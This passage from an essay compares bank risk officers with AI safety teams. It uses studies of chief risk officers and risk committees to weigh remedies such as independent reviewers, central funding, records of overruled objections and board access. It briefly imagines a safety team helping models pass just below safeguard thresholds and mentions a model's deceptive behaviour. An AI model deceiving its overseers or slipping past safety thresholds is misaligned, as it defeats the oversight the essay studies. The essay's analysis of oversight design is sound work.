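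Saxon's risk managers made tools, such as quarterly risk reports, that spread their way of thinking to other departments. They used business managers' ideas to improve the tools and made sure everyone could understand the results, but they kept control of how the tools worked. A bank manager, for example, could suggest a clearer chart of property loans but not remove the riskiest loans from it. The risk managers also looked for important problems themselves instead of waiting for requests.

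This is a promising model for a safety team that builds tests or monitors, because product staff can help improve a tool without deciding what it measures. But Mikes and colleagues compared only two banks, and they were explaining the risk managers' influence, not the banks' losses. A risk manager could become influential by producing reports that executives enjoy reading, even if those reports did nothing to reduce losses.

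### Did risk managers make banks safer?

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested whether banks with powerful risk managers took fewer dangerous risks. They examined 72 listed US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the country's banking assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they combined six facts about a bank into one index:

- whether it had a chief risk officer, an official in charge of risk across the whole company;
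- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives;
- how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance;
- whether that committee met more often than the average for all the banks.

They measured danger by how far a bank's shares fell on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. The average fall on those days was 4.7%. When the index was one standard deviation higher, which is a typical difference between banks, the fall was 5.4% smaller the following year, at about 4.4%. When they compared each bank with itself in other years, the fall was 13.2% smaller, at about 4.1%. Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans and better profits during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008.

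A cautious bank might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid bad loans, without the officer being the reason for the better lending. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation. Banks that had suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions in the following decade, and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of a constant level of caution, but a bank can become more cautious and strengthen its risk function in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further statistical tests, which suggest that such changes can't explain the whole result, but they still think the two explanations are very difficult to separate.

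*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) found that banks that appointed a chief risk officer went on to hold more of the new and untested derivatives that contributed to the financial crisis. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a group of mortgages. The study covered the 157 largest US banks, according to Ncontracts' *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017), and its data ran from 1995 to 2010.

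Pernell, Jung and Dobbin think the risk officers redefined their job as maximizing the return for a given amount of risk, which made new derivatives attractive. Pernell told the American Sociological Association that the officers "rebranded themselves" and began to see a bank's margin for error as a waste of shareholders' money. Appointing a risk officer may also have made other managers less careful, because they thought someone else was now managing risk.

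If this is right, the risk officers became useful by moving away from their original purpose. An AI safety team might change in the same way, starting by testing whether a model is safe and ending by advising on how to get it just below the threshold that would require stronger safeguards. The team would be busy and welcome at every launch meeting, and it might believe it was helping, since each model would pass the tests.

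The link between risk officers and derivatives could also arise because a bank that plans to trade more derivatives has a good reason to hire someone who understands them. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with more derivatives trading tended to have stronger risk functions the following year, as one would expect if the trading came first. The two groups of researchers also measured different things. A bank with a powerful risk officer might hold more derivatives and still lose less in a crisis, if the officer knew which ones to avoid.

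The appointment of a risk officer is also weak evidence of the officer's power. In Ellul and Yerramilli's sample, the share of banks with a chief risk officer rose from 40% in 1994 to 100% in 2008, the year of the worst bank failures. Even in 2009, the officer was among the five highest-paid executives at fewer than half of these banks. High pay suggests that a bank values its risk officer, but the officer may still never have stopped a trade.

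*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) uses a change in the law to make a cleaner test. After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board. Those with at least $50 billion also had to have a chief risk officer who reported directly to both the chief executive and that committee. The paper compares how risk changed at banks that already met these requirements and at banks that had to change to meet them. It also compares banks just above the two size thresholds with banks just below them.

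Balasubramanyan and colleagues used data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. Neither the committee nor the officer significantly reduced risk, and one method gave weak evidence that the officer increased it. Risk fell considerably after the law passed, but the fall can't be credited to these two requirements. They suggest that other aspects of risk management may matter more, which would fit Ellul and Yerramilli's results. Their results apply best to banks near the size limits, and to banks that created the posts because the law made them, where executives may not have planned to listen to a risk officer.

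### Which remedies would help?

A company can try to protect a useful team's independence in several ways. None of these researchers tested them in an AI company, but their findings show how each might fail.

**Separating builders from reviewers** would help with the homework team's filter, because a reviewer who didn't build it would have different ideas about how to break it and less to lose if it failed. But the reviewers could become like Huising's biosafety officers, who knew the documents but not the laboratories. To avoid this, a company could let reviewers sit with the builders, read their code and attend their meetings during development, while a different manager judges the reviewers' work. METR's staff at Anthropic have a similar arrangement, with internal access but an outside employer. In a team of five, the same person will sometimes have to do both jobs, but the team could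 still borrow a tester from another product for the final check.

Paying reviewers from a central budget removes the product lead's easiest way to punish them, but it would not make them influential. At the university Huising studied, academic departments paid the central administration for the work of both groups, and the biosafety officers still lost much of their authority. A central budget also makes reviewers dependent on whoever controls it. One person Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed said that an ethics team's work could be "wiped out overnight" by people in power, and others worried about cuts during an economic downturn.

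Safety tools can be more secure when product budgets pay for them, because a product team that depends on a filter will defend it when the company looks for savings. Nobody on that team will defend a reviewer who keeps finding faults, so it makes sense to pay for reviewers from a central budget. The company could charge every product a fixed percentage for reviews, whether or not its lead wants them, much as OpenAI makes research teams provide the computing power for monitoring their own training runs.

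A record of overruled objections takes little work to keep and would fill a gap, since many of the ethics staff interviewed in 2023 did not know how product teams had reached their decisions. The record should contain what the safety team asked for, how likely it thought the harm was, who refused the request and why. The estimate of likelihood lets others judge an objection fairly when nothing goes wrong. If a team objects to ten launches and gives each a 20% chance of a serious fault, about two should turn out badly. The other eight objections are not false alarms, so the team should lose little trust over them, and the record therefore lowers L in the formula.

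The company should not record everything. When the radiation staff found a dangerous needle in an ordinary bin, they made the laboratory remove it and arranged new training, and nobody outside heard about it. One of them explained that they kept a good relationship with researchers by fixing problems without a record. People tell an inspector more if not every admission ends up in a file. But informal fixes also prevent others from learning that ten laboratories have made the same mistake. One solution is to count such mistakes without naming anyone, and to keep full records only when a safety team and a product team disagree and someone more senior decides. Even then, lawyers may advise against writing down an objection that could later appear in court, so the rule requiring these records needs to come from the board or a regulator.

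A direct line to the board has the most research behind it, and the results are mixed. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), who found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had better share returns in 2007 and 2008, while having a risk committee made no difference. They also cite Hines and Peters (2015), who concluded that when financial institutions voluntarily created risk committees, the move was largely symbolic. The Dodd-Frank rules required chief risk officers to have a direct line to the risk committee and had no measurable effect on risk, but public documents did not show whether each officer had one.

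The directors also have to understand what they hear. In 69% of the yearly observations in Ellul and Yerramilli's data, no independent director on the risk committee had worked in finance. A safety researcher who explains a model's deceptive behaviour to a committee that lacks expertise in AI could easily lose the argument to a chief executive who has known its members for years.

How often staff use their line to the directors matters too. If a safety lead speaks to directors only when something has gone badly wrong, asking for a meeting amounts to accusing the chief executive, and most people will put it off. Meeting every quarter, partly without executives, makes these conversations routine. Facebook's privacy assessor has had such meetings since 2020 because the FTC's order requires them. A safety lead with the same arrangement could bring the record of overruled objections each time,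 without having to decide whether that quarter's were serious enough to justify a meeting.
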